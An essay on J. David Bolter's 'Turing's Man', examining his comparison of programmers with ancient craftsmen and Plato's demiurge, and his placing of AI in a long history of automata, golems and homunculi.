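# J. David Bolter on the programmer as creator in Turing's Man

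## Bolter's book and its claim about technology and thought

*Turing's Man: Western Culture in the Computer Age* (1984), by the classicist J. David Bolter, is about how computers affect the way people think. It focuses on the ideas of nature, the mind and creative work that people take from the machines around them, more than on the machines themselves. The title refers to Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who described the computer in theory before anyone had built one and later proposed a test for telling a thinking machine from a person. Bolter compares the programmer to the ancient craftsman and to the demiurge, the divine craftsman in Plato's *Timaeus*. He treats artificial intelligence as the latest form of an old wish to make human beings through skill.

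Bolter, born in 1951, took a doctorate in classics at the University of North Carolina in 1977 and a master's degree in computer science there a year later. Barnet (2012) describes his early work with computers in *Machine Enhanced (Re)minding*, a history of hypertext software that draws on interviews with him. As a student, Bolter assisted David Packard, who led the classics department's work with computers, on IBYCUS, a small system for editing and searching classical texts. Bolter kept the machine running for a few years after Packard left, and told Barnet that he began to think about the computer's impact as a technology during this time. He spent 1982–83 as a visiting fellow at the Yale AI Project, where researchers were building networks of linked ideas and, as he remembers it, believed they were modelling the mind. *Turing's Man* came out the following spring. Bolter later moved to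 Georgia Tech and is now better known as a scholar of digital media and for Storyspace, a program for writing hypertext fiction that he made with the novelist Michael Joyce.

The evidence for what Bolter argued in 1984 is the passages that reviewers and other readers quoted from the book, its table of contents, and *Artificial Intelligence* (1984), an essay he published in the journal *Daedalus* that summer. The essay gives his reasoning at length, but it is a separate piece and mentions the Greek craftsman only in passing. The quotations are in his words, but other people chose them. The chapter titles show only which subjects he covered and in what order.

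### Defining technologies

Bolter's central term is "defining technology". In his New York Times review, Christopher Lehmann-Haupt (1984) quotes the definition: such a technology "develops links, metaphorical or otherwise, with a culture's science, philosophy, or literature", and it is always available as a "metaphor, example, model, or symbol". A device therefore qualifies by how people use it in thought, and it need not be large or expensive, or do much of a society's work. Dan Knox (2004), in a student annotation of the first two chapters, notes that Bolter accepted that electric lighting and mass communications had some effect on how people see themselves. Bolter gave the computer the central place because it had become the dominant metaphor for the human mind.

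The sequence begins in Greece with the drop spindle and the potter's wheel. A drop spindle is a rod with a hook and a round weight, the whorl. The spinner sets it turning and lets it hang, and the rotation twists the fibres into thread. Plato put a gigantic one at the end of the *Republic*, in the Myth of Er, the story of a soldier who comes back from the dead and tells what he saw. In Plato's description all the revolutions of the heavens turn on the "spindle of Necessity". Its whorl is really eight whorls, one inside another like nested vessels, and Plato remarks that the shape is that of the whorl people use on earth. (Necessity is a goddess in this passage. In the *Timaeus* the same word means the resistance of the material from which the demiurge makes the world.)

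Bolter generalised from cases like this one. In a sentence that Knox quotes, he says the ancients saw "the principles of manual technology" at work, hugely enlarged, in the universe around them. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, found this part very convincing. Bolter argues that the philosophies of Plato and Aristotle reflect weaving and pottery, crafts in which a maker imposes form on matter. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Pre-machine Clues to Post-machine Experience* (2008), Bolter says that an Athenian pottery might employ seventy men who worked from set designs, but each pot still kept some trace of the potter who made it. He also suggests that perhaps slavery kept the ancients content with their traditional sources of power, so that they felt none of the later European drive to invent new ones.

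In Western Europe the weight-driven clock took over the spindle's role and divided time into arbitrary, equal units. According to Knox's summary, Bolter held that this led thinkers to treat time as an abstract quantity, and that advances in astronomy followed, including Copernicus's heliocentric theory and Kepler's laws. Descartes and Leibniz compared human and animal bodies to clockwork. Bolter calls the influence of clockwork on the mechanistic philosophers the best historical example of a technology shaping people's view of their own nature. The steam engine followed, and with it a picture of the body as a heat engine that burns fuel and produces power. Bolter connected this new interest in power with the urge to dominate nature, and with the abuse of workers and land during the industrial revolution.

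The computer descends from both the clock and the steam engine. In the *Daedalus* essay, Bolter places it at the end of a long movement towards machines that run on their own, which included the windmill, the power loom and the assembly line. The computer also brings a new picture of nature. The Greeks saw the universe as a living thing, and the mechanists saw it as a moving machine. People who think through the computer see it as data, which they can capture and compute.

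Knox thought that Bolter's argument looked at first like technological determinism in the manner of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist of media. Bolter's claim in the essay is more cautious. He writes that contemporary technology has always conditioned the human self-image "in part", and he names social conventions and the work of poets and philosophers as other influences. His examples fit this cautious version better. Plato used a spindle, a household tool, to picture the heavens, but this does not show that he would have pictured them differently without it. Influence may also run in the other direction. The Dutch review *Alles veilig* ("All safe") suggests that only a person who already thought like a clock could have made the first clock.

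### Turing machines and programs

Ayer observed that most of the book is technical detail, and the comparison between programmers and craftsmen depends on some of it. The basic idea is the Turing machine, an abstract definition that Turing set out in a 1936 paper on logic. Bolter explains it as a self-contained game. The board is a tape of cells, each of which holds a 0, a 1 or a blank, and a marker points to one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states (two, in Bolter's example). For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move the marker one cell left or right, and which state comes next. Another rule ends the game, and whatever is then on the tape is the answer. For instance, three rules are enough to swap all the 0s and 1s in a row of digits: on a 0, write 1 and move right; on a 1, write 0 and move right;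 on a blank, stop. Calculating the thrust that will put a spacecraft into orbit, one of Bolter's examples, requires far more rules but the same kinds of moves.

One Turing machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if the other machine's rules are on its tape. This is the principle behind programming. A program is a list of instructions, held in the computer as symbols, that makes a general machine behave like a particular one. The programmer works with symbols rather than wood or metal. In the *Daedalus* essay Bolter describes the main part of the job as choosing a data structure, which means deciding how strings of ones and zeros are ordered and what they stand for. Once loaded and started, the program may run for hours without attention, and it can surprise its author, often (Bolter adds) with a disastrous error.

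Turing's imaginary tape can be as long as a task requires, but a real computer has limited memory and time. Bolter quotes the chess writer David Levy, who put the number of possible chess games at more than 10¹²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A machine could in principle play perfect chess by examining every line of play to its end, but this is physically impossible because a single move would take millions of years. Programmers face milder forms of this problem all the time.

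### Turing's man and the ancient world

"Turing's man" is Bolter's name for a person who sees human beings as information processors and nature as information to be processed. In the passage that John Ziman quoted when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1985, Bolter writes that the computer "is giving us a new definition of man", and gives the name to those who accept it. The name therefore describes a belief, which people who have never programmed may hold and some programmers may reject. Bolter's essay mentions psychologists who speak as a matter of course of visual "input" and of "storing and retrieving" memories. But he thought that working with computers draws people towards the belief. In a sentence that Ayer quotes, he writes that "we are all liable to become Turing's men" if we work with the computer closely and for long enough to think and speak in its terms.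 His argument doesn't depend on whether machines come to match human intelligence. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century a computer would often pass for a person in conversation, and Knox reports that Bolter was interested in how believing Turing affected society.

Bolter argues that the outlook of the computer age is in many ways closer to that of the ancient world than to the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress. According to his publisher's description, the programmer and the classical philosopher are both wary of infinity, accept that human achievement has necessary limits, and care more about results than about motives.

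The wariness of infinity comes from the limits of the machine. A digital computer holds a finite number of separate symbols, so it must cut an endless decimal short and replace a continuous curve with a series of points. Greek philosophers were wary of infinity for different reasons. Aristotle, for example, allowed that a length can be divided forever but denied that an infinite whole ever actually exists. Ayer noted that Bolter often returns to the Turing machine's finite capacity, but thought this limit mattered less than Bolter supposed, since the brain also has a finite number of cells.

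Programmers learn to accept limits partly through daily practice. Ziman described programming as "a highly disciplined craft" in which no one can break the rules or exceed the bounds of time and memory, although he wondered whether Bolter was right that this was equally true of Greek pottery and temple building. The reviewer in *Alles veilig* hoped that people who use computers, because they think in steps and stay aware of what the machine cannot do, might form a view of the world that has no room for limitless growth and treats any solution as one of several possible ones. Bolter wrote that Turing's man "does not speak of 'destiny' but rather of 'options'".

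Bolter uses "Faustian" for the Western European character between the Middle Ages and the computer, after the scholar of legend who sells his soul for knowledge and power. Faustian man analyses a thing to understand it fully, whereas Turing's man, in a sentence Lehmann-Haupt quotes, "analyzes not primarily to understand but to act". Turing's man treats knowledge as a skill, which he proves by getting the right answer to the right question. Lehmann-Haupt compares this with knowing how to spin or to throw a pot. The publisher's word "motives" is a little narrow for the idea, since in the quoted passages Bolter contrasts results with depth of every kind. In the *Daedalus* essay, he describes artificial intelligence as imitation that aims at "the same visible results without worrying about causes".

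Bolter saw only a partial resemblance to antiquity, calling computer technology "a curious combination of ancient and Western European technical qualities". Turing's man keeps and even extends the Faustian habit of taking things apart, but gives up the hope of reaching a fundamental level. Bolter counted himself among "the last generation of the Western European mentality", which would have to reconcile itself to Turing's man as a successor who did not altogether share its view of self and world.

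### Where creation enters the book

Bolter divided the book into twelve chapters. It opens with an introduction and the history of defining technologies, followed by three chapters on how computers work and how they handle mathematics and logic. Space, time, language and memory then each have a chapter. Lehmann-Haupt found that chapter after chapter followed the same pattern, which became slightly repetitious by the end. In this pattern, the computer brings a Western development to its climax and also leads back to Greece.

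Bolter discusses creation in general before he turns to the attempt to create a mind. The sections of chapter 10, "Creator and creation", are "Coherence and correspondence", "Electronic limits", "Creating by hand and by machine", "Reason and necessity" and "Electronic play". Reason and necessity are also the two causes from which Plato's demiurge has to produce a world. Chapter 11 covers artificial intelligence. It opens with "Turing's game", the test of 1950, and continues with "The technology of making man" and "Artifact and artificer". According to Ziman, Bolter placed the attempt to create a mind in a line with the clockwork automata of earlier centuries.

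The concluding chapter includes a section called "From Socrates to Faust to Turing" and ends with "The computer as a tool" and "Synthetic intelligence". Synthetic intelligence is Bolter's alternative to artificial intelligence. In Ziman's description, the computer remains a tool directed by a human intellect, which it supplements with instant recall and tireless logic.

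## The programmer compared with the craftsman and with Plato's demiurge

A Greek potter worked with clay and a wheel and was judged by his pots, much as a programmer works with memory, a processor and a task, and the program is judged by its answers. Turing's man, who treats knowledge as a skill, would see little difference between these two kinds of success. In the passage from his book that *Pre-machine Clues to Post-machine Experience* reproduces, Bolter says that the ancient craftsman's tools "became extensions of his hands" and that technical discoveries came from clever observation without theory. In his *Daedalus* essay he describes computer simulation in similar terms, as "educated trial and error". The programmer sets up some conditions and tries out several futures, such as what happens to a county's air if a refinery is built in one of its cities, and what happens to jobs there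 if it isn't. The programmer then chooses the option with the fewest drawbacks, whereas a mathematician would want an exact solution with a proof. Bolter distrusted the claims people made for artificial intelligence, but he called its more ingenious programs "triumphs of craftsmanship".

The comparison also fits the programmer's material. If a craftsman's work is to impose form on matter, a programmer does so with bits, which are about as formless as matter can be. The eight bits 01010101 can stand for the number 85 or, in the usual code for text, the capital letter U, and nothing in the bits themselves determines which.

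Limits made early programming a craft in a stricter sense. In *Histories of Techne*, a history of how programmers have understood their own skill, Mingyi Yu quotes John Backus, who led the team behind the Fortran programming language. Backus remembered the programming of the 1950s as "a black art". Memory was small, the machines were unreliable, and programmers relied on tricks that often worked on only one machine. In *False Frankensteins*, the political theorist Andrew Sabl (2001) finds the habits of a craft in a 1986 interview with Bill Gates. Gates and two colleagues had known by heart the whole of their first BASIC interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in the BASIC language. It had to fit into 4 kilobytes, about as many characters as two pages of a paperback. Gates liked to work alone, because then "every line is yours". He still remembered the notes that a more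 experienced programmer had written on his code, as an apprentice might remember a master's corrections.

By 2001 Sabl thought that few programmers could still work like this, because programs had grown too large for anyone to know by heart and cheap memory had removed a good reason to write them carefully. Others had never wanted programming to be a craft. Yu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1975 that a craftsman has no conscious grip on his subject and just "knows" how to use his tools. Dijkstra wanted programmers to put their knowledge into words so they could pass it on. Computing also differed from Greek pottery in that the theory came before the machine. The comparison best fits people who programmed small machines with little memory, and Bolter himself had spent several years looking after a small machine.

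### The demiurge in the *Timaeus*

Plato's demiurge is also a craftsman, since *dēmiourgos* was an ordinary Greek word for an artisan before Plato used it for the maker of the world. Ayer, Lehmann-Haupt and Ziman do not quote Bolter on the demiurge, but the section title "Reason and necessity" in his tenth chapter reasonably suggests that he had the *Timaeus* in mind there. Plato's text is enough to test the comparison, however Bolter used it in detail.

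Timaeus, the main speaker in Plato's *Timaeus*, says that a maker who copies an unchangeable pattern produces something "fair and perfect", in Benjamin Jowett's translation, and that a maker who copies a created thing does not. He also holds that the world is the fairest of all things that have come into being and that its maker is good. In R. G. Bury's 1929 translation, he concludes that the maker must therefore have looked to an eternal model, and that the world must be a copy.

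The demiurge starts with existing material. He takes over everything visible, which is in "discordant and disorderly motion", and puts it in order because order is better. He is free of envy and wants everything to resemble himself "so far as possible", a qualification Plato repeats several times. Reason is better than unreason, and only a thing with a soul can have reason, so he puts reason into soul and soul into body, which makes the world a living creature.

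The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005) emphasises that the order the demiurge brings is partly mathematical. The world needs fire to be visible and earth to be solid, and something has to hold the two together. Timaeus thinks that the best bond is a proportion, and that solid things need two middle terms where flat ones need only one. For example, 12 and 18 fit between the cubes 8 and 27, since 8 is to 12 as 12 is to 18 and as 18 is to 27. So the demiurge sets air and water between fire and earth, keeping the ratios as nearly equal as he can.

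Later Timaeus starts again, because he has so far described mainly the works of intelligence. He now explains that the created world is a mixture of intelligence and what Plato calls Necessity. In his account, intelligence persuaded Necessity to bring "the greater part of created things to perfection". The materials behave in their own ways, and intelligence has to work with that behaviour.

A later example in the dialogue is the human head. The demiurge has left lesser gods to make mortal bodies, and they discover that thick bone and plenty of flesh are incompatible with keen perception. A well-padded head would let people live longer, but the gods choose a thin skull and a sharper mind, which make life shorter but better.

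A God who creates from nothing, as standard Christian doctrine came to hold, has no such excuse. Theophilus, a second-century bishop of Antioch, argued against the Platonists that there would be nothing remarkable in a God who made the world out of existing matter, because a human craftsman does as much whenever someone gives him material. Theophilus thought this dependence on existing matter unworthy of God, but it makes the demiurge useful in a book about accepting limits, because he can be wise and good at his work and still produce a world with faults.

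### What resists the programmer

Storing one third in a computer illustrates this, though the example is not Bolter's. In binary, the places after the point are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and one third is 0.010101…, without end. A machine that keeps eight places stores 0.01010101, which is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256, or 85/256. Three of these thirds add up to 255/256, so a test for whether the total is exactly 1 fails.

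The programmer has several ways round the problem. The program can accept any total within 1/100 of 1. Using sixteen places would cut the shortfall to 1/65,536. The programmer could also use base three, in which one third is 0.1, but then the digits of one half never end. Storing the whole numbers 1 and 3 as a pair represents one third exactly, but no such pair can represent the square root of 2. Eight binary places have only 256 combinations, and whichever 256 numbers the programmer assigns to them, every other number must be rounded to one of those. The programmer can decide where the error falls and how large an error is tolerable, but some error will remain, which is close to what Plato means by persuading Necessity.

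The programmer's limits are less fixed than the demiurge's, because people made the hardware. An engineer chose the limit of eight places, and a customer with more money can buy a machine with sixty-four. Many of the programmer's other limits also come from budgets. The demiurge could not get more material, because he had used all the fire, water, air and earth there was. Some limits of hardware do come from nature. Bolter mentions that signals take a tiny fraction of a second to cross a chip, and no engineer can reduce that time to zero.

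Sabl has a better candidate, that information resists arrangement. Quicksort, a method for alphabetizing names, picks one name, splits the rest into a pile that comes before it and a pile that comes after, and repeats this on each pile. It works well when the piles are about equal. The programmer can't know in advance which name will divide them evenly, and going through the whole pile to find out would use up the time the method is meant to save. For 1,000 names, a simple version needs about 11,000 comparisons on average and 499,500 at worst.

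This trap is easier to escape than Sabl makes it sound. Other methods avoid the worst case, though they usually need extra memory or extra steps. But no method that compares names two at a time can guarantee to sort every list of 1,000 names in fewer than 8,530 comparisons, on any machine.

A limit like that is as firm as anything in the *Timaeus*, but it has a different source. In Plato's account, the maker brings number and proportion to the material, and the material limits what he can do with it. The programmer's material limits him very little, and some of the hardest limits he faces come from mathematics itself.

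Frederick Brooks, who founded the department where Bolter took his computer science degree, wrote about this pliable medium in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He pointed out that wood splits and paint smears, whereas a programmer builds with something close to pure thought and can rework it easily. But Brooks, who had managed the development of a very large operating system for IBM, didn't think a pliable medium made programming easy. Carpenters can blame the wood for some failures, but when a program fails, the fault is usually in the ideas behind it. Programmers who expect no trouble from their medium promise to finish sooner than they can.

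The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), calling the programmer a creator of universes and their only lawgiver. The programmer can write a world without gravity, or one where gravity weakens with distance in a different way, and the computer will carry it out. Weizenbaum meant this as a warning, because he thought this power corrupted some programmers. His lawgiver resembles the God who creates from nothing more than the demiurge, who has to use fire and earth as he finds them. Weizenbaum was right that the programmer can choose the laws freely, but the machine still has to calculate their effects with a limited number of digits, so the programmer cannot recover the missing 1/256 by changing the laws.

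### Models, surprises and meaning

If Brooks was right about where the faults are, the eternal model is the weakest point in the comparison with the demiurge. A sorting program does have something like an eternal model, because the rules of alphabetical order exist before anyone writes the program, and running it cannot change them. But a payroll program follows tax rules that a legislature may change next year. In his essay Bolter calls every significant program a simulation, an attempt to recreate some part of the world. Timaeus begins with the rule that a copy of a created thing is neither fair nor perfect, and under that rule most programs are such copies. Customers also tend to find out what they want by seeing a version that does something else, and the programmer then has to revise the model as well as the program.

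Surprises also make the comparison awkward. Plato's world falls short because of its material, and Timaeus calls Necessity the straying cause. A computer in working order doesn't stray from its instructions. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, the physicist John Ziman likened the computer to a perfectly literal servant who is told to clear the dishes off the table and misses what the order meant. He also observed that every step of a computation is transparent while the whole is opaque, as in algebra. For example, a version of Quicksort that always picks the first name in the pile is slowest on a list that is already in order. This absurd result follows from instructions that are each correct.

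A system may be too large for anyone to see as a whole. Alan Jacobs, in *Computer Control*, an essay on how little people understand the machines they use, quotes the computer designer Daniel Hillis on what happens when such a system goes wrong. The programmers of the separate parts can often show that each part does what it should, and they may all be right. The mistake is in what they decided the parts should do and how the parts should fit together. So when a program surprises its programmers, they learn something new about their own work, which makes them more like a potter opening the kiln than like the demiurge.

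Ziman had a different objection to treating programming as pure technique. He wrote that electronic messages, however skilfully woven, convey nothing until the programmer gives them meaning. The eight bits that represent a number close to one third also represent the letter U. A pot, by comparison, holds water whatever anyone thinks of it. Bolter partly recognised this, since he described the programmer as translating the outside world into computer language and the results back again.

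Ziman thought this made the programmer like a scientific theorist, who also moves between a closed, formal system and the open world of experience. In weather forecasting, the computer works out temperatures, pressures and winds for the next two days, but a person has to look at the map to see a front coming in from the Atlantic. Ziman allowed that a program can pick out fronts too, once people have told it what to look for. The demiurge has no translating to do, because he has put reason into his world and it can think for itself.

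The comparison with theorists also weakens one of Bolter's contrasts. Bolter held that the real world is continuous, infinite and connected, while a program is "discrete, conventional, finite, isolated". Ziman replied that this description of programs fits all scientific theories. Every theorist selects some features of the world and leaves out others, draws boundaries, and turns approximations into exact formulae. Newton worked out the consequences of his theory with the calculus and long arithmetic, and a scientist who runs a simulation does the same kind of thing. Ziman was right about selection and boundaries, so programmers are not the only ones who make closed worlds. He was less right about "discrete", because the calculus deals with continuous change and arithmetic on paper can treat a third exactly, so that three thirds make one.

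Timaeus, the main speaker in the *Timaeus*, resembles Ziman's theorist. He warns Socrates that an account of a copy can only be likely, and that human beings should be content if theirs is as likely as any other. A person who simulates the weather is more like Timaeus than the demiurge, because they are giving an account of something that already exists.

### Trained systems and AI-written code

All these comparisons assume that somebody writes the rules, but the developers of most current AI systems write only some of them. They set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, mostly random at first, and a procedure that changes the values a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. In some ways this training is closer to Plato's account than ordinary programming is. The material begins in disorder, and the result is mostly good. "Persuaded"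 also describes training better than it describes writing an instruction, because the developers can't dictate the result line by line.

The model fits worse than before, however. The examples are largely things that people have written, drawn or photographed, and by Plato's rule copying those cannot produce anything perfect. The developers also have trouble understanding the order they have produced. Yu quotes the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who thought that people must either write the code themselves, at enormous length and expense, or leave the job to machines that "derive code from their own environment" and then be unable to read it.

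The ancient craftsman is a better match for developers of trained systems, who judge a system mainly by its results and have found many of their methods by trial and error, with an explanation coming later if at all. Bolter's description of Greek technical discovery fits this work better than it fit the programming of 1984.

AI systems now write much of the code that people used to write by hand. A person describes what the program should do, then checks the result by reading or running it. Sabl's remarks about computer users apply here. He wrote that someone who chooses "sort" from a menu knows less about sorting than a filing clerk does, and he cited Aristotle's view that a master only has to know how to order what the slave has to know how to do. Programmers who have AI write their code run the same risk although, unlike most menu users, they can read and test what they receive. Plato's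 demiurge also delegates, leaving the lesser gods to make mortal bodies and decide how thick the skull should be.

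## The old wish to make artificial human beings

In a passage of *Turing's Man* that John Ziman quoted in the London Review of Books, Bolter treats artificial intelligence as the latest in a long line of attempts to produce a person "by other than the ordinary reproductive means". He says the people who try this hope to rise above the place that nature appears to have given them.

Ziman summarizes the project in three stages, at each of which people copied whatever they took to be essential to a human being. The Greeks found the essence of a thing in its outward form and told of a statue that came to life. In the age of Descartes, people were obsessed with mechanism and built clockwork figures. In the computer age, people try to copy a sound mind and leave out the body. This fits Bolter's idea of a defining technology, since people who picture human nature as a kind of machine are likely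 to try building one.

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the sculptor Pygmalion dislikes real women, carves a perfect one in ivory and falls in love with her. He prays to Venus, the statue becomes a living woman, and he marries her. Ziman mentions Pygmalion and the clockwork automaton in summarising Bolter. Ziman also uses the word "golem", the name for a man of clay in Jewish legend, for what AI researchers hope to build. That word is Ziman's own, and none of the reviewers quotes Bolter on golems.

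### The machines in Bolter's essay

In his *Daedalus* essay, Bolter lists machines that people actually built. The oldest are the moving figures on mechanical clocks, which he dates to the thirteenth century. In "Machines in the Garden", a chapter of *Renaissance Futurities*, the historian Jessica Riskin dates the familiar ones about a hundred years later. By the mid-fourteenth century, a mechanical man with a mallet was striking the hours on towers across Europe. The English called him Jack and the Germans Hans. Strasbourg Cathedral had a mechanical rooster that flapped its wings and crowed, and a later version of its clock added a figure of Death that struck the hour with a bone.

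Bolter next mentions the gardens of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where falling water moved figures of Neptune, Orpheus, nymphs and shepherds. Riskin describes older and ruder devices at the chateau of Hesdin in northern France, which had mechanical monkeys covered in real skins by the early fourteenth century. A later owner, Duke Philip the Good of Burgundy, added a wooden hermit that spoke to visitors and eight pipes "for wetting ladies from below".

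The most famous automata date from the eighteenth century. Bolter describes Jacques de Vaucanson's duck of 1738, which could quack, eat and excrete. In *Digital People*, a history of artificial beings, Perkowitz (2004) adds that the duck was made of gold-plated copper and had more than a thousand parts. It didn't really digest its food. According to the American Physical Society (APS), no machine did so until 2006, when the artist Wim Delvoye unveiled one and sold its output to collectors. The Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his son built a boy who wrote with pen and ink and a girl who played a keyboard instrument. In *Homo Artificialis*, a dissertation on artificial humans, Smith points out that the girl's fingers move separately, so she really plays the instrument.

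Inventors next turned to electricity. In the early twentieth century, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played one kind of chess ending, king and rook against a lone king. Around 1950, the physiologist Grey Walter designed a "turtle" that found its way around obstacles on the floor.

In the essay, Bolter claims only that all these devices were attempts to imitate "some aspect of human or animal nature". This is a much weaker claim than the one Ziman quotes from the book, and the list supports it much better, since a duck and a turtle fit poorly in a project to make human beings.

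### Toymakers and programmers

Bolter called AI researchers toymakers whose toys were expensive, powerful and prestigious. He thought the makers of automata had expressed excitement about a new precision technology, which had more practical uses in the machines of the industrial revolution. In the same way, he argued, AI programs showed what electronics could do. He granted that programming required training and rigour that toymaking had not. But he thought AI researchers were especially anxious about status, because even some other computer specialists questioned their work.

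Bolter expects them to reply that gears were the wrong technology. They would say that the writing boy's human looks are unimportant, and that solving problems and using language matter, which only electronics makes possible. The boy could repeat only one or a few messages, and his maker had to express each of them in gears. Bolter saw "some justice" in this reply, because a computer is more flexible than a clock or an electromechanical switchboard.

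An automaton from about 1800 helps show how fair the reply is. Henri Maillardet, who had worked with Jaquet-Droz, built a seated figure that writes three poems and makes four drawings. Perkowitz watched it work at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Its memory is a set of 96 brass cams, discs with carefully shaped edges. As a disc turns, a metal finger resting on its edge rises and falls, which guides the arm. The machine needs 250 pounds of material to store and produce those seven pieces, and adding a fourth poem would mean cutting new cams, whereas a programmer could just type it in. The Jaquet-Droz boy was a little more capable than the reply suggests, since it could write any text of up to forty letters, though that is too short for much of a conversation.

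The researchers had a weaker case if they thought the toymakers' aims were trivial. In 1741 Vaucanson announced that he hoped to build a figure with circulation, breathing and digestion, from which people could learn about states of health and how to cure disease. Bolter reports that AI researchers make a similar claim for a good program, that it is enough like a person to teach us about human thought. Vaucanson therefore resembles them more than the word "toymaker" suggests. Riskin (2003), in *The Defecating Duck*, calls Vaucanson's duck the "improbable forebear" of modern machines that simulate animal and intelligent processes. She also told Stanford University that researchers who build artificial creatures today have "an extraordinary amount in common" with their predecessors of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

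### One project or several

As an argument, the case for a single project that leads to AI needs these premises:

1. People in every age have tried to make human beings by skill, in order to rise above their place in nature.
2. Each age used its own technology to copy what it took to be essential to a human being.
3. AI researchers use the computer to copy reasoning, which our age takes to be essential.

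Some people add that every earlier attempt failed, and conclude that this one will fail too.

The motive is the hardest part to find in the historical record. The Catholic Church was the main patron of early automata, and Riskin describes a mechanical Christ at Boxley Abbey in Kent that frowned, smiled and rolled its eyes for crowds of pilgrims. At Strasbourg, a bearded figure attached to the organ heckled the priest and sang rude songs at Pentecost. The people responsible wanted devotion or laughter, and nothing suggests that they were trying to make a man. Morgan (2024) argues from a 1587 guide to the Medici villa at Pratolino that visitors' astonishment at the garden's moving statues was mainly aesthetic. Vaucanson is a better example for Bolter, since Voltaire and La Mettrie both called him a new Prometheus, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods.

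The homunculus, or little man, fits Bolter's words better than any machine does. LaGrandeur (2014), in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents*, gives the recipe of the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus. The maker seals a man's semen in a flask and keeps it in warm horse dung for forty days, until it stirs. He then feeds it a preparation of human blood every day for forty weeks, and it becomes a complete but very small infant. The recipe depends on Aristotle's theory that semen gives a child form and life while the mother supplies only nourishing matter, which made it seem possible to replace her. These makers did mean to bypass ordinary reproduction, but they took their idea from a theory of biology and very little from the machines of their time.

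Golems first appear in late twelfth-century commentaries on the *Book of Creation*, a Jewish mystical text. According to the Stanford Humanities Center's *Artificial Men*, which follows the historian Gershom Scholem, the rabbi recited combinations of letters over a clay figure, and his ecstatic sense of sharing in God's act mattered more than any practical result. In one early version, Ben Sira and his father Jeremiah work for three years and produce a man with the Hebrew word for "truth" on his forehead. The man tells them to rub out the first letter, which leaves the word for "dead", and not to make another man in case the world falls into idolatry. They rub it out, and he crumbles to dust. The ritual might count as rising above the human place in nature, but the story is a warning against it.

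The historian William Newman considers golems and homunculi "utterly different". *Artificial Men* argues in response that they express a similar longing, and traces the long history of artificial men to men's desire to reproduce without women, though that desire is hard to see in a chess machine.

LaGrandeur finds a more practical connection in how writers came to treat both creatures, as servants with unusual powers and a lower standing than humans. By the sixteenth century, a golem in their stories could wait on its maker during a long journey. Aristotle had already imagined self-moving tools as a more convenient kind of slave. A wish for servants explains AI at least as well as a wish to rise above nature. It also fits Bolter's account of the people funding AI research in 1984, who hoped for robots to replace workers, more accurate bombs, and programs that would obey executives and military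 officers.

The idea that each age copies what it takes to be essential also has counterexamples. Greek stories gave artificial beings more than outward form. Perkowitz describes Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled Crete, threw rocks at threatening ships and died when Medea opened the vein in his ankle. The god Hephaestus made golden handmaidens to help him walk, and in the *Iliad* they can think and speak. Descartes believed that the body was a machine, but also that reason set human beings apart and that no machine could hold a meaningful conversation. By his standards, the makers of clockwork people copied the body but left out what was essential.

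It would be more accurate to say that people copy what their tools can handle. Gears are good at repeating a movement, so the clockmakers built figures that wrote and played music. Bolter himself observes that AI programmers had to "work close to their machine's natural talents", which in 1984 were logic and well-defined games such as chess.

Pygmalion's story is hard to treat as the first stage of an engineering project, because the sculptor makes only the statue and a goddess turns it into a woman. The earliest known source was a Greek history of Cyprus from the third century BCE, but according to Beguš (2025), in *Artificial Humanities*, the Roman poet Ovid introduced the transformation. In some medieval versions Pygmalion isn't the sculptor and only falls in love with the statue. Beguš argues that modern ideas of the "humanlike", the "artificial" and the "machine" don't apply to Ovid's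 poem. An engineer who builds an artificial woman first appears in the late nineteenth century, in Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *The Future Eve*.

Other historians have become wary of stories in which old automata lead up to modern robots. Gulizia (2016), reviewing a book on medieval automata, names four who avoid this, including Riskin and Adelheid Voskuhl. Voskuhl argues that the makers of the Jaquet-Droz musician were not trying to replicate a human being, and that it copied the bodily practices of its time, which had cultural and political meaning. Riskin does see a likeness, but between two particular periods, the eighteenth century and the present. In *Eighteenth-Century Wetware* she describes an intense interest in artificial life from the 1730s to the 1790s and asks what set it apart from the projects before and after it.

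These objections still leave a continuity of stories, which later builders know and borrow from. Beguš argues that fiction helped to steer AI towards humanlike machines. Joseph Weizenbaum named his 1960s conversation program ELIZA after the flower seller who learns to speak like a duchess in Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*. Bolter notes that AI enthusiasts knew about the old automata and included them in their histories. But someone can admire an automaton without going on to build one. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, was enchanted as a boy by a silver automaton of a dancing lady. He later bought it and displayed it at home beside his calculating machines, which were meant to produce mathematical tables without errors.

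### What the earlier failures show

In his 1985 review Ziman called the goal of AI "clearly unattainable in a practical sense". Bolter, more cautiously, expected some programs to work well and others less well, and he thought AI would grow in importance as a way of looking at the mind whether or not its programs succeeded. He predicted that AI would eventually lose its "messianic quality" and that essays about it would seem as quaint as La Mettrie's *L'Homme-Machine*, which had caused a scandal in the eighteenth century by explaining human beings as clockwork.

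A record of failure is good evidence against a new attempt only if that attempt is likely to fail for the same reasons. Centuries of failed attempts to fly, for example, did not show that the attempt in 1903 would fail. Maillardet's figure could never answer a question, because everything it could write was already cut into its brass. A computer doesn't have that limitation, so the history of clockwork is weak evidence about what computers can do.

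Whether these attempts failed also depends on their aim. If the aim was to imitate some aspect of human or animal nature, many of the old machines succeeded. Vaucanson's flute player blew air through a real flute, and Walter's turtle steered around furniture. Large language models have succeeded at something much harder. Bolter thought it would be a long time before a home computer could reliably summarise the *New York Times*, and Beguš now describes machines that use human language at a humanlike level. If the aim was to make a human being, nobody has come close with gears or computers, and most AI developers aren't trying to make one.

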